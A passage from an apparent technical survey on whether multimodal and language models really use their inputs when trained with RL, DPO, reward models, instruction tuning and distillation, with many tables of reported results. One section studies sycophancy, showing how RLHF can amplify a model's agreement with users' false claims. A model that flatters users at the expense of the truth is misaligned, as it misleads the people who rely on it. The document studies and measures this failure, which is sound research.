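$$q<\frac{0.9}{\lambda}$$

The limit is 0.9 at strength 1 and 0.45 at strength 2, so the penalty trains the model to answer incorrectly when it can reliably answer a question from the frames in any order. A strength below 0.9 would avoid this because a right answer would always earn more than a wrong one.

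This matters if shuffling often leaves the right answer unchanged. Shuffling changes the order of the frames but not their content, and a single frame can show what someone did after opening a door. Xu built the test questions from NExT-QA, a set of questions about everyday videos. In *Lost in Time*, Cores, Dorkenwald and colleagues (2024) tested the video model Tarsier-34B on NExT-QA with altered input. Random guessing would score 20%.

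| Input | Accuracy on NExT-QA |
|---|---|
| Frames in order | 79.0% |
| Frames reversed | 77.6% |
| Frames shuffled | 78.5% |
| One random frame | 71.3% |
| Text only | 47.6% |

Tarsier-34B clearly used the images, but the order of the frames made almost no difference. Xu's questions were about time, so order might matter more for them. Sadhu and Cooper (2026), in *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?*, tested several models, including Qwen3-VL-8B, on 300 of NExT-QA's temporal questions and on two other sets. In 38 of 41 evaluations, including all those on NExT-QA, the 95% interval for the advantage of ordered frames contained zero. The intervals were typically about 10 points wide, so a modest benefit is still possible. Sadhu and Cooper also warn that a model may still be able to recover the original answer from shuffled frames.

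Shuffling does matter for some questions. In *Moment-Video* (2026), a benchmark about brief events, shuffling cut Qwen 3.6-27B's accuracy at counting events from 21.4% to 11.0%, but its accuracy on whether an event was visible barely changed, going from 28.9% to 29.6%. A penalty on unchanged answers would make sense for the counting questions but not the visibility questions.

### More watching or more changing

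Accuracy on ordered videos fell from 82% without Xu's penalty to 61% at strength 1 and 55% at strength 2, which suggests that the penalty did not make the model process the videos more carefully. Xu also reports the share of answers that were right and did not change when the videos were shuffled. Combining these figures splits the answers into four groups.

| Answer to the ordered video | After shuffling | No penalty | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
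|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Same | 78% | 47% | 38% |
| Right | Changes | 4% | 14% | 17% |
| Wrong | Same | 13% | 20% | 10% |
| Wrong | Changes | 5% | 19% | 35% |

As the penalty's strength rose from 0 to 2, the share of answers that changed increased by 43 points. Answers that were wrong on the ordered video accounted for 30 of those points, and answers that were right accounted for 13. Most of the fall in the score therefore came from wrong answers that changed, as one would expect if the penalty taught the model to change its answers instead of paying attention to the video.

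Xu infers that the shortcut had inflated accuracy, because accuracy fell by 27 points while the score fell by 43. This would be convincing if the lost answers had been lucky guesses from language, but they may have been based on the content of the frames. The test can't distinguish the two because it never removed the video. Some of the 13-point increase may reflect better use of order, but the model could also have learned to recognize jumbled frames and answer them differently.

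The early rise in the score is ambiguous for the same reason. Suppose shuffling never changes the right answer, and a model's errors on the original and shuffled versions are unrelated. If its accuracy on each version improves from 80% to 90%, the share of questions it gets right both times rises from 64% to 81%. The frame-shuffling score would rise too, even though the model had only become better at reading the frames. Xu's results show a fast change in both seeds, but they don't show that the model stopped using the video.

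An ordinary reward doesn't always make answers less dependent on frame order. Sadhu and Cooper trained Qwen3-VL-4B on questions about simulated collisions with no penalty of this kind. Before training, the model did slightly worse with ordered frames than with shuffled ones. Afterwards it did 12 points better with ordered frames, a shift of 16 points (95% interval 3 to 29).

### Late intervention

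The evidence that late intervention works less well is also limited. Each late run lasted only 50 steps, while the run that reversed on its own at strength 1 had 150. A late penalty might be just as able to reverse the behavior but need more steps.

One reason to expect a delay is that GRPO compares rewards within a group of answers. Once a model reliably gives the same right answer to both versions of a video, every answer in a group earns 0 with a penalty strength of 1, so the penalty has no effect on that question until the rewards differ.

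The comparison may also reflect differences between individual runs. Xu's evidence that an early penalty prevents the shortcut is a run that began from a checkpoint before the rise. The 150-step run began from nearly the same point and had a penalty of the same strength from the start, but its score still climbed to 0.89 before it fell. Xu used a single model and repeated only the run without a penalty, with two seeds in total, so the results for strength and timing each come from one run per condition.

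### Rewarding only the appropriate changes

A more precise reward would depend on whether the answer should change when the input does. In *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) make a reversed or mirrored copy of each training video. A text-only model reads the question and predicts whether the copy should have a different answer. For example, reversing a video should change whether a door is opening or closing, but not the door's color.

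On the original video, the model in training earns the correctness reward only for the right answer. On the copy, it earns a reward for giving a different answer if the answer should change, and for giving the same answer if it shouldn't. A bonus increases the reward for each kind of success when the other is common. Unlike Xu's penalty at strength 1, this scheme never gives a wrong answer to the original video a higher reward than a right one.

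Du and colleagues compared their method with ordinary GRPO and two earlier methods on Qwen3-VL-8B. *Video-R1* (2025) introduced T-GRPO, which gives right answers a bonus when the model does better with ordered frames than with shuffled ones. *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models* (2025) introduced ArrowRL, which rewards answers that differ from the model's answer to the reversed video. It also rewards similarity to the correct answer, so that being different isn't enough. The test contained 1,507 pairs of videos, and the two videos in each pair had the same question but different answers.

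| Training | Original videos right | Both videos in a pair right |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 78.9% | 50.4% |
| GRPO | 79.9% | 52.4% |
| ArrowRL | 80.3% | 52.2% |
| T-GRPO | 80.8% | 54.5% |
| Du and colleagues' method | 81.6% | 58.1% |

Here the model became more sensitive to changes in the video without losing accuracy on the originals. When Du and colleagues shuffled the frames, the share of pairs their model got right fell from 58.1% to 13.2%, about the same as guessing, so this test did depend on frame order. But the gains were uneven. On questions about the direction of movement, the share rose only from 18.2% to 19.8%.

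They also explain why a bonus like T-GRPO's can have little effect. If two of four answers are right and both receive a bonus of 0.3, the rewards are 1.3, 1.3, 0 and 0. After GRPO divides by their spread, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as without the bonus. Du and colleagues avoid this by also training on the model's answers to the altered videos. When they used those answers only to calculate a bonus, the 4B model got 48.8% of pairs right instead of 54.8%, close to the 48.2% from ordinary GRPO.

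## Do preference training and reward models use the whole input?

The preferred response in a pair is often recognizable from its style or plausibility alone, so preference training can also teach a model to ignore the image or the question. A reward model can learn the same shortcut, which then affects any policy trained on its scores.

### Choosing a response without the image

Suppose a photo shows a woman chopping carrots. The preferred response describes just that, while the rejected one adds a sleeping dog and an antique clock. If many rejected responses contain extra details, a model can learn to avoid them without using the photos.

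To see how this affects DPO, split the score of a response $y$ into a part $a(q,y)$ that depends only on the question and the response, and a part $b(m,q,y)$ that also depends on the image $m$. The loss depends on the margin between the preferred and rejected responses:

$$s(y_w)-s(y_l)=\big[a(q,y_w)-a(q,y_l)\big]+\big[b(m,q,y_w)-b(m,q,y_l)\big]$$

Either bracket can make the margin large. The gradient is proportional to $1-\sigma(\text{margin})$, so if the first bracket reaches 3 on its own, the gradient is about a tenth of its value at a margin of 0. As in gradient starvation, little gradient is left for learning to use the image.

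Wang and colleagues found signs that preference training can fail to use images. They trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small vision-language model, on 10,000 preference pairs, once with the images and once without. They then tested both versions on MMHalBench, where GPT-4 scores answers from 0 to 6. The version trained without images scored about the same as the other or slightly better. The researchers call this problem "unconditional preference" because the learned preference doesn't depend on the image.

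Ordinary DPO raised the score only from 2.11 to 2.28, so the comparison could have revealed only a small benefit from the images. As with blind training in reinforcement learning, the comparison also doesn't show that the model ignored the images during the test.

### Holding the response fixed

MDPO, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, adds a comparison in which only the image changes. Let $m$ be the original image and $m'$ a random crop of it that lacks much of the relevant information. The new loss is

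$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cond}}=-\log\sigma\big(s(y_w\mid m)-s(y_w\mid m')\big)$$

The question and the response are the same on both sides, so $a(q,y_w)$ cancels and the response's plausibility no longer affects the loss. The model can lower this loss only by scoring the response differently when the image changes.

MDPO also adds an anchor. Ordinary DPO rewards only the gap between two responses, so it can lower the probability of the preferred response as long as it lowers that of the rejected one more. The anchor discourages this with the loss $-\log\sigma(s(y_w\mid m)-\delta)$, where $\delta$ is 0 by default. The full MDPO loss is the sum of these two terms and the ordinary DPO loss.

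| Model and training | MMHalBench score | MMHalBench hallucination rate | Object HalBench responses naming an absent object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-3B, before | 2.11 | 58% | 43.0% |
| Bunny-3B, DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 44.3% |
| Bunny-3B, MDPO | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, before | 2.19 | 57% | 54.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, DPO | 2.14 | 65% | 49.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, MDPO | 2.39 | 54% | 35.7% |

Most of Bunny's improvement came from the image comparison. Bunny scored 2.36 on MMHalBench without this comparison and 2.50 without the anchor. The choice of $m'$ also mattered. When Wang and colleagues used an unrelated image instead of a crop, 40.7% of Bunny's responses on Object HalBench named an object that wasn't in the image, probably because an unrelated image is too easy to tell apart from the original.

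On a third benchmark, AMBER, the share of a picture's objects mentioned in Bunny's descriptions also fell after MDPO, from 75.6% to 67.4%. Mentioning fewer objects would reduce hallucinations even if the model used images no better. This can't be the whole explanation, because LLaVA hallucinated less on AMBER while its descriptions mentioned about as many of the objects as before.

A later comparison was less favorable to MDPO. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, trained three models on a different set of preference pairs. On MMHalBench, LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate was 51.0% before training, 37.5% after ordinary DPO and 49.8% after MDPO. MDPO also did worse than ordinary DPO on both Qwen2.5-VL models. The paper's own method, which compares the original image with three varied alternatives, reduced LLaVA's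 rate to 32.3% but only matched ordinary DPO on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, at 11.5%.

The settings may have put MDPO at a disadvantage. The researchers kept its original $\beta$ of 0.1 but used 0.5 for their own method, which did worse at 0.1. Even so, the results suggest that adding an image comparison doesn't reliably improve on ordinary DPO. Whether it helps depends heavily on the data, the settings and the choice of altered images.

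### Video and sound

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *OmniDPO*, applied the same idea to models that take video, sound and text. For each question about a video, they generated a preferred response using a written description of the soundtrack and a rejected response without it. They also made a noisy copy $v'$ of each video $v$ and a noisy copy $u'$ of each soundtrack $u$. For one example, with the weights they used, the loss is

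$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\log\sigma\big(s(y_w\mid v,u)-s(y_w\mid v',u)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s(y_w\mid v,u)-s(y_w\mid v,u')\big)$$

On questions where the sound might lead a model to report something that isn't in the video, Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy went from 74.1% to 71.7% with ordinary DPO and to 84.4% with OmniDPO. On the reverse test, where the video might suggest a sound that isn't there, its accuracy went from 67.6% to 68.7% with DPO and to 77.5% with OmniDPO. The gains were much smaller for a second model, MiniCPM-o-2.6, at 2.2 and 3.9 points.

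Qwen2.5-Omni improved largely by answering "yes" less often. On the first test, the reported precision and recall imply that it correctly answered "no" to about 60% of the questions whose answer was "no" before training and 90% afterwards. Its accuracy on questions whose answer was "yes" fell from 89% to 79%. Some of this could be a general shift toward answering "no", but that alone would not usually raise one rate so much more than it lowered the other.

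Training a model to use one input more can make it worse with another. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni with only the video comparison, its rate of correctly rejecting things that weren't there fell from 78.0% to 63.0% on a set of questions about sound, and from 90.5% to 66.0% on a set that combined video and sound. With both comparisons, the rates rose to 83.5% and 94.5%.

### Making the rejected response plausible

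Another approach is to make the rejected response harder to recognize from the text. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Modality-Balancing Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models by Adversarial Negative Mining*, first measure how much an image contributes to a response. Their *image information gain* is

$$\mathrm{IIG}=\log p(y\mid q,m)-\log p(y\mid q,m_{\text{blank}})$$

A response that is ten times as likely with the image as with a blank image has a gain of about 2.3. The researchers chose 10,000 existing responses with high gains as the preferred responses. They made small changes to each image's pixels to make the preferred response as unlikely as possible, and used the model's answer to the altered image as the rejected response. For example, Qwen2-VL-7B named the Colosseum and the Pantheon when asked to identify the landmarks in one altered image.

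Training compares the two responses given the original image. The rejected response is a fluent answer to the question, so plausibility is a less useful clue than it would be if the rejected response contained random errors. But the preferred responses come from an existing data set and the rejected ones from the model, so a difference in style could still be enough to tell them apart.

The full method combines these pairs with GRPO training on about 2,000 multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, where correct answers are rewarded. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

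| Training | Responses naming an absent object |
|---|---|
| Before | 14.1% |
| Pairs made with random noise | 12.4% |
| Pairs made with targeted changes | 7.5% |
| Questions with checkable answers only | 9.1% |
| Full method | 6.4% |

Targeted changes worked much better than random noise. But rewarding correct answers without any altered images also produced most of the improvement. During training on the targeted pairs alone, the information gain of the preferred responses rose, which means their probability increased more with the image than with a blank. Scores on general benchmarks changed little. On MMStar, for example, the full method raised accuracy from 62.0% to 63.0%.

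### Preference pairs that all penalize the image

Preference pairs can also change which input a model follows when two inputs disagree. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) gave models one passage as text and another as an image of text. The passages supported different wrong answers to questions the models could already answer correctly without them. Which passage a model followed often depended on their order, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B tended to follow the second.

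They measured the imbalance as

$$G=100\times\frac{F_I-F_T}{F_I+F_T}$$

where $F_I$ and $F_T$ are the rates at which the model follows the picture and the text. A score of 0 means that it follows them equally often, and a positive score means that it follows the picture more.

The researchers then trained the model with DPO on 1,834 pairs. Each pair came with a picture of a misleading passage. The preferred response gave the true answer, and the rejected one gave the answer in the picture. For comparison, they used supervised fine-tuning, which trains directly on the desired responses, on a similar but larger set. The starting scores differ slightly between the two experiments.

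| Training | Picture first, text second | Text first, picture second |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | −68.9 | 68.5 |
| After DPO | −88.1 | 65.6 |
| Before supervised fine-tuning | −69.0 | 73.8 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | −67.1 | 52.0 |

When the text came second, the model followed the text about 5 times as often as the picture before DPO and about 16 times as often afterwards. When the picture came second, it still followed the picture about 5 times as often as the text. Only 135 pairs of passages were suitable for testing this model, so the small improvement when the picture came second could be due to chance.

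The preference pairs may explain this result, because every rejected answer came from a picture and none came from misleading text. A model could do well on them by relying less on pictures, without getting better at recognizing false information. Supervised fine-tuning didn't have the same side effect, but its data also included examples where a picture and a written claim disagreed, so the comparison doesn't show that DPO itself caused it.

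### Reward models that don't need the image

Reward models learn from the same kind of pairs, so they can learn the same shortcuts. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) built reward models from InternVL2-8B using three sets of preference pairs about images. They removed the images during training, testing or both, and measured how often each model scored the preferred response higher.

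| Images in training | Images in test | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| No | Yes | 86.2% | 99.8% | 84.0% |
| Yes | No | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |
| No | No | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |

A reward model that never received an image was almost as accurate as one that always did. POVID shows how this can happen. It made rejected responses by inserting errors into good ones, and this often added descriptions unrelated to the question. A reward model could learn to penalize those descriptions whether or not they were true.

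Length was another clue, since the preferred response was the longer one in 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs but 31.5% of POVID pairs. But when Li, Wen and colleagues balanced the lengths in the test sets, the text-only models' accuracy fell only slightly, so the models must have used other clues too.

These clues didn't transfer well. The reward models trained with images averaged 91.4% accuracy on new pairs from the data set each was trained on, but 68.1% on pairs from the other two. The model trained on POVID scored 47.8% on one of those two, slightly worse than guessing.

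The researchers then used a text-only reward model to divide the unfamiliar pairs into those it judged correctly and those it didn't. Reward models trained with images were on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs the text-only model got wrong. Some of that gap could come from difficult or mislabeled pairs, which any reward model would tend to get wrong. But the gap shrank in every test when the researchers changed the training to discourage text-only shortcuts.

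Their correction trains a text-only reward model alongside the main one. If the text-only model's loss on a pair is $L_t$ and the main model's loss is $L$, that pair's weight in the main model's training is

$$w=\frac{L_t}{L+L_t}$$

Suppose the main model's loss on a pair is 0.5. If the text-only model's loss is 0.05, the pair's weight is 0.09. If the text-only model's loss is 2, the weight is 0.8. The main model therefore learns mostly from pairs that are hard to judge from the text alone. Accuracy on unfamiliar data sets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on familiar ones fell slightly, from 91.4% to 90.2%.

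Training on text isn't harmful in itself. *BaseReward* (2025) reports that adding text-only preference data improves reward models for images, and *MSRL* (2026) trains its reward model on text before moving to captions and then to images. In those text-only tasks, the text is the intended input. But a reward model that is already good at judging text may learn less about checking images, as in blocking.

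### Reward models without the question

Reward models that score written solutions to mathematics problems may neglect the question. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that removing the question generally changed the scores less than removing parts of the solution did. Replacing the numbers in the question with random ones changed the scores much more, especially on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

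They also had a small Llama model with 1 billion parameters write eight solutions to each problem, and had each of two reward models choose the best. One judged whole solutions, and the other was trained to judge individual steps. These are the average accuracies of the chosen solutions on four benchmarks.

| What the reward model received | Whole-solution model | Step-by-step model |
|---|---|---|
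| No reward model used | 24.8% | 24.8% |
| Question and full solution | 35.2% | 33.0% |
| Full solution only | 32.2% | 31.1% |
| Question and second half of the solution | 32.2% | 30.8% |
| Question and first half of the solution | 32.6% | 29.7% |
| Full solution with a different question | 24.0% | 23.2% |

The table supports only part of the researchers' conclusion that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent, and that understanding the question matters less than people assume. Without the question, the reward models still provided 71% and 77% of their usual benefit. But with the wrong question they provided none, so they must have been using the question when it was there.

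A likely reason for the difference is that a solution often repeats the numbers in the question and states what needs to be found, so a reward model can recover much of the question from the solution. A mismatch between the question and the solution does affect the score. Even so, for the whole-solution model, removing the question did about as much damage as removing half the solution.

### From the reward model to the policy

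Reinforcement learning can turn a reward model's blind spot into a habit of the policy. If training maximizes a reward $r$ with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_0$, the best policy $\pi^*$ satisfies the following equation for any two responses A and B:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(A\mid m,q)}{\pi^*(B\mid m,q)}=\log\frac{\pi_0(A\mid m,q)}{\pi_0(B\mid m,q)}+\frac{r(A)-r(B)}{\beta}$$

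If the reward model ignores the image, the last term is the same for every image. Suppose A is right for one image and B for another, and the reference policy chooses the right response 80% of the time for each. If the reward model scores A $3\beta$ higher than B, the trained policy chooses A 99% of the time for the first image and 83% for the second. The image still affects the probabilities, but the policy usually chooses A for both.

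A reward model that relies on text-only shortcuts can also pass this flaw on to a model's answers by selecting among them, without any further training. Li, Wen and colleagues had InternVL2-8B write 64 answers to each question and used their reward models to choose one. Without selection, InternVL2-8B scored 43.4 on MM-Vet, a general test of vision-language models. Selection by the ordinary reward model trained on RLHF-V lowered the score to 39.9, while selection by the corrected version raised it to 44.5. The ordinary model trained on VLFeedback raised it to 49.0, so a reward model with text-only shortcuts can still improve results.

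In one experiment, *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model on images and sound, with a separate model scoring how well responses described each input. The visual and audio scores had equal weight in the reward, but the scoring model awarded the visual one about three times as often. Training increased the effect of images on the answers and left the effect of sound unchanged. The scoring model may not be the only cause, because GRPO without this reward still increased the effect of images about twice as much as the effect of sound.

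### The user's opinion as an input

A user's stated opinion can also predict which response people prefer. Suppose a user sends a photo and writes, "I think this mole is harmless. What do you see?" The designers want the answer to depend on the photo, but people comparing two responses may favor the one that agrees with the user. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth.

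*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues found that, in a preference data set published by Anthropic, people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. They also found that optimizing for a reward model's scores sometimes made responses more agreeable but less truthful.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces this effect from the comparisons to the reward model and then to the policy. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training a policy on a reward model's scores. The equation above shows how this training can amplify sycophancy. Suppose a model agrees with a false claim in half its responses, and the reward model scores every agreeing response $2\beta$ higher. The best policy then agrees 88% of the time.

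The paper proposes correcting sycophancy by finding the policy closest to the normally trained one that agrees with users no more than the model did before training. This prevents training from making sycophancy worse but doesn't remove what was already there. Limiting agreement could also be a disadvantage when users are right, for example about their own symptoms.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can stop models from learning to be agreeable instead of better, because a choice between two responses can't separate the two qualities. That seems too strong. If the data include enough pairs where the user is wrong and the preferred response contradicts them, agreement stops reliably predicting which response is preferred. Labelers would need to know the right answer, which may be difficult or expensive, but the pairwise format doesn't prevent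 it.

Wang and colleagues ran a controlled test with images. Some MMHalBench questions contain a false claim about the picture, so the model must choose between the user's words and the image. On these questions, the Bunny model scored 0.83 out of 6 before training, 1.50 after ordinary DPO and 4.17 after MDPO. Both methods used the same preference pairs and training settings, so MDPO's advantage over DPO came from its added losses, including the one that compares images. There were only 12 such questions, but the gain was much larger than in any other category.

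## When does a model follow a document over its memory?

Researchers test whether a language model relies on a document or on its memory by giving it documents that contradict what it remembers. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, called these cases knowledge conflicts and found that popular models relied too much on memory. Later studies found that models can also rely too much on the document, and training after pretraining can push a model toward either source.

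### A rise and then a fall

Instruction tuning trains a pretrained model to imitate good responses to requests, many of which come with a document or other context. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) found that this training makes models follow documents more closely only at first.

The experiments tested Llama2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B repeatedly during tuning on three common instruction data sets. One test used biographies of 500 real people with some facts changed, and another asked 400 questions about invented world events. A third asked for a famous saying with the wrong ending, such as "Absence makes the heart grow heavy" instead of "grow fonder". The score was the share of responses that contained the answer given in the prompt.

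When the researchers tuned Llama2-7B on the TULU data set, its score on the invented events rose from 40% to almost 90% and then gradually declined. Its score on the sayings rose from 40% to 70% before it fell. Meanwhile, the model's average on four standard benchmarks kept improving, even though one of them was SQuAD, a reading test in which the answer appears word for word in the passage. Telling the model to prioritize the document didn't prevent the decline.

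In the paper's main example, the score rose from 30% to 60%, then fell to about 35%. The tuned model still followed its context slightly more than the pretrained one did, but it had lost most of its earlier gain. The peak often came well before the model had been trained on every example once, so ordinary overfitting is an unlikely cause.

### Examples that memory can answer

Goyal and colleagues tested several explanations by removing different examples from the training data.

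| Training data for Llama2-7B | Does the score fall after its peak? |
|---|---|
| Alpaca, a general instruction data set | Yes |
| Alpaca without examples that name countries or capitals, tested on capitals | Yes |
| Only the Alpaca examples that include a context, about 30% | Yes |
| Alpaca without the quarter of examples easiest to predict without their context | Barely |
| SQuAD | Yes |
| SQuAD without the quarter of examples easiest to predict without their passage | No |

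The second row suggests that the model wasn't just memorizing facts that contradicted the test documents. The third shows that the decline happens even when every training example includes context. The decline depends on whether the training examples *require* their context. For example, if the question is which country Lionel Messi plays for, a summary of his career adds little to what the model remembers.

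Some tuning examples require the context only for the start of the response. Suppose the task is to list the five top scorers from a country named in the context. During tuning, the model predicts each word of the response after seeing the correct words before it. Once it has seen the first player's name, it can work out the country and recall the other four.

Goyal and colleagues argue that the two kinds of example dominate training at different times. Suppose a data set contains 50 examples that require the document and 50 that the model could also answer from memory. At first, the model gives the right answer a probability of 10% on the first kind and 90% on the second. With cross-entropy, an example's influence on training depends on how far the right answer's probability falls short of 100%. These shortfalls add up to 45 for the first kind and 5 for the second. After the model learns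 to read documents, its probabilities might be 98% and 92%, and the totals become 1 and 4. The examples it can answer from memory now have most of the influence, and the model can reduce their loss by relying more on memory.

The researchers prove a version of this for a transformer with one layer and one attention head. Its input has three parts, such as "Bangkok", "Thailand" and "capital". The model can get the answer from the first part (the context) or from what it associates with the second (the subject). If at least half of the examples require the context, the first training step shifts attention towards the context and the second shifts it back towards the subject. The proof holds the stored associations fixed and requires a suitably chosen learning rate. It shows that the shift in attention can reverse, but two steps in a tiny network can't establish why a large model declines over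 hundreds of steps.

Two further results suggest why the decline might continue. Adding examples of pure recall increases the pull towards the subject. If training can also change the stored associations, the model starts to memorize the answers to examples that used to require their context, which turns them into examples it can answer from memory.

The model learns to use the document because memory alone leaves a large error on some examples, but it later shifts back towards memory. This differs from blocking, in which a cue learned earlier prevents a second one from gaining strength.

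### Partial remedies

Removing the examples that the model can answer from memory worked best, but it lowered scores on standard benchmarks compared with training on all of Alpaca. It also requires a data set that separates the request from the document, and many data sets do not.

Goyal and colleagues also tried adding counterfactual documents, in which a program had replaced the names that answered the questions. When these documents amounted to 10% of the size of Alpaca, the model followed altered biographies much more often but did no better on the sayings, and its accuracy on SQuAD fell from 76% to 62%. When these documents amounted to only 1% of the size of TULU, they made little difference.

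A third remedy was to update only the parts of the network that control where attention goes, so that the model would memorize fewer new facts. This helped on the invented events but not on the biographies or the sayings, and it could also lower benchmark scores.

### The effect of the chat format

An instruction-tuned model may use its input less partly because of how the prompt labels that input. Chat models receive text in a *chat template*, which marks which parts come from the user and which come from the assistant. In *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) asked eight open models, before and after instruction tuning, to find a sentence hidden in a long, irrelevant text.

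Most of the models made more errors after tuning when prompted with a chat template. Without the template, the tuned models made fewer errors, and some did better than their pretrained versions. Llama-2-13B-Chat, for example, reproduced 92.1% of the key words with the template and 95.8% without it. Tuning had therefore not destroyed the ability to find information. However, the test doesn't measure whether a model would prefer a document to its memory, because it contains no contradictions between the two.

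The template also reduced models' attention to the user's text. When Wang and colleagues artificially increased that attention, Llama-2-13B-Chat's score rose to 93.8%, which closed less than half the gap to its score without the template. Its accuracy on DROP, a reading test that also requires counting and arithmetic, fell slightly. The shift in attention may explain part of the problem, but probably not all of it.

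The researchers attribute the shift to training examples that the model can answer with little help from the user's text. They scored each example by how much attention a small tuned model gave to that text while processing the response. Only 10% to 23% of the instructions in three popular data sets passed their threshold. They then added a marker to those instructions during tuning so that users could later add it to their requests.

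With the marker, a version of Llama-2-7B found 70% of the key words instead of 34%. But its score on MT-Bench, a general test of conversation that GPT-4 grades out of 10, fell from 6.5 to 5.7. The marker raised accuracy on SQuAD by 0.2 to 2.9 points in all nine combinations of model and data set, and lowered the MT-Bench score in three. The model may have learned to associate the marker with other traits of the marked examples, such as their style.

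### Tuning with and without documents

In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tuned three models on about 29,000 examples, once with relevant documents and once without. They then tested both versions of each model on 11 sets of questions, with documents provided, including one set where the documents contradict well-known facts.

| Model | Average, tuned without documents | Average, tuned with documents | Contradictory documents, tuned without | Contradictory documents, tuned with |
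|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.9% | 59.2% | 54.1% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.7% | 61.5% | 60.7% | 72.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.2% | 66.5% | 58.2% | 71.0% |

Lee and colleagues compared two models at the end of training, while Goyal and colleagues followed each model over time and found that reliance on the context falls even when every example includes one. Both findings could hold, because a model tuned with documents could pass its peak reliance on them and still follow them more than a model tuned without them.

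The models tuned with documents did worse on test questions that came without them. To find out why, Lee and colleagues also trained models on false answers, with or without documents that supported them. The models trained without documents memorized more of the false answers and forgot more of what they had known. Those trained with documents kept more of their original knowledge and did better whenever the test supplied a document, whether it was true or false. Models seem to memorize less of a document's content during training when the document is in the prompt.

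Lee and colleagues also turned the tuned language models into vision-language models, using identical training on images. The versions first tuned with text documents scored 17 to 19 points higher on a test that penalized invented details in image descriptions. They gained less than one point on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is present. Learning to use text in the prompt may help a model use images, but the size of the gain depends on the test.

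A single model has to compromise between answering from documents and answering from memory. With a fixed number of training examples, a mix of about half with documents and half without gave the most balanced results. Using two models, one for prompts with a document and one for prompts without, did slightly better, averaging 56.7 against 55.6 for a mixed model. Because the choice of model depends only on whether a document is present, it can't protect the user from a false document.

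Training on documents can also weaken other skills. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) tuned the chat model Vicuna-7B on tasks that depend on a document. The model became more faithful to its documents, but its scores for following instructions fell by 37.9%. Shorter responses were part of the reason, but the scores fell even among responses of similar length.

### Evidence bypass in distillation

On-policy distillation trains a student to match a teacher's probabilities at each point in the student's own response. The usual loss at one point is the *reverse KL divergence*

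$$D=\sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_T(v)}$$

where $\pi_\theta(v)$ and $\pi_T(v)$ are the probabilities that the student and teacher give to token $v$, a word or word fragment. The loss is 0 when they match. The student and teacher both see the document, so one might expect the student to learn to use it as the teacher does.

Xu and colleagues tested this on questions about scientific papers. In each paper, they changed one fact that determined the answer, such as a gain of 4.2 points to 2.4, and updated every passage that depended on it. They left the question and the rest of the paper unchanged. They call it *evidence bypass* when a model answers correctly with the original paper and then gives the same answer with the edited one. The bypass rate is the retention rate defined earlier.

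The main student was Qwen3-4B, and its teacher was a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. The questions came from QASPER, a data set about papers on natural language processing. The results are averages over three random seeds.

| Training | Right on original papers | Right on edited papers | Bypass rate | Declines to answer when evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 49.0% | 44.5% | 20.1% | 22.0% |
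| Imitating correct answers | 50.2% | 43.8% | 23.7% | 19.2% |
| Imitating the teacher's correct reasoning | 51.4% | 42.3% | 29.6% | 16.0% |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% | 14.4% |

Distillation made the student more accurate on the original papers and less accurate on the edited ones. These two changes differed by 8.7 points (95% interval 5.1 to 12.4). The two bypass rates aren't directly comparable, but the share of all questions where the student was right on the original paper and kept that answer on the edited one rose from about 10% before distillation to 19% afterwards.

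Accuracy fell only when the edits changed what the evidence said. When the researchers reworded the relevant passages without changing their meaning, accuracy rose by 3.2 points, almost as much as on the original papers. But the share of the student's claims that the paper supported fell from 69.8% to 57.0%. With a smaller student and with a second data set, accuracy also rose on the original papers and fell on those with changed evidence.

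Xu and colleagues also measured how strongly the student preferred the original answer when it hadn't seen the paper. Distillation raised the bypass rate from 12% to 17% in the quarter of questions where this preference was weakest, and from 29% to 49% in the quarter where it was strongest. We would expect this if training strengthened answers the student already remembered, but the measurements don't identify the mechanism inside the model.

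### Showing the teacher where to look

The best results came from giving the teacher extra information during training. In one version, the teacher received the passage that determined the answer, while the student still saw only the question and the paper.

| Change to on-policy distillation | Right on original papers | Right on edited papers | Bypass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% |
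| Teacher sees which paragraphs contain the evidence | 57.3% | 47.8% | 22.8% |
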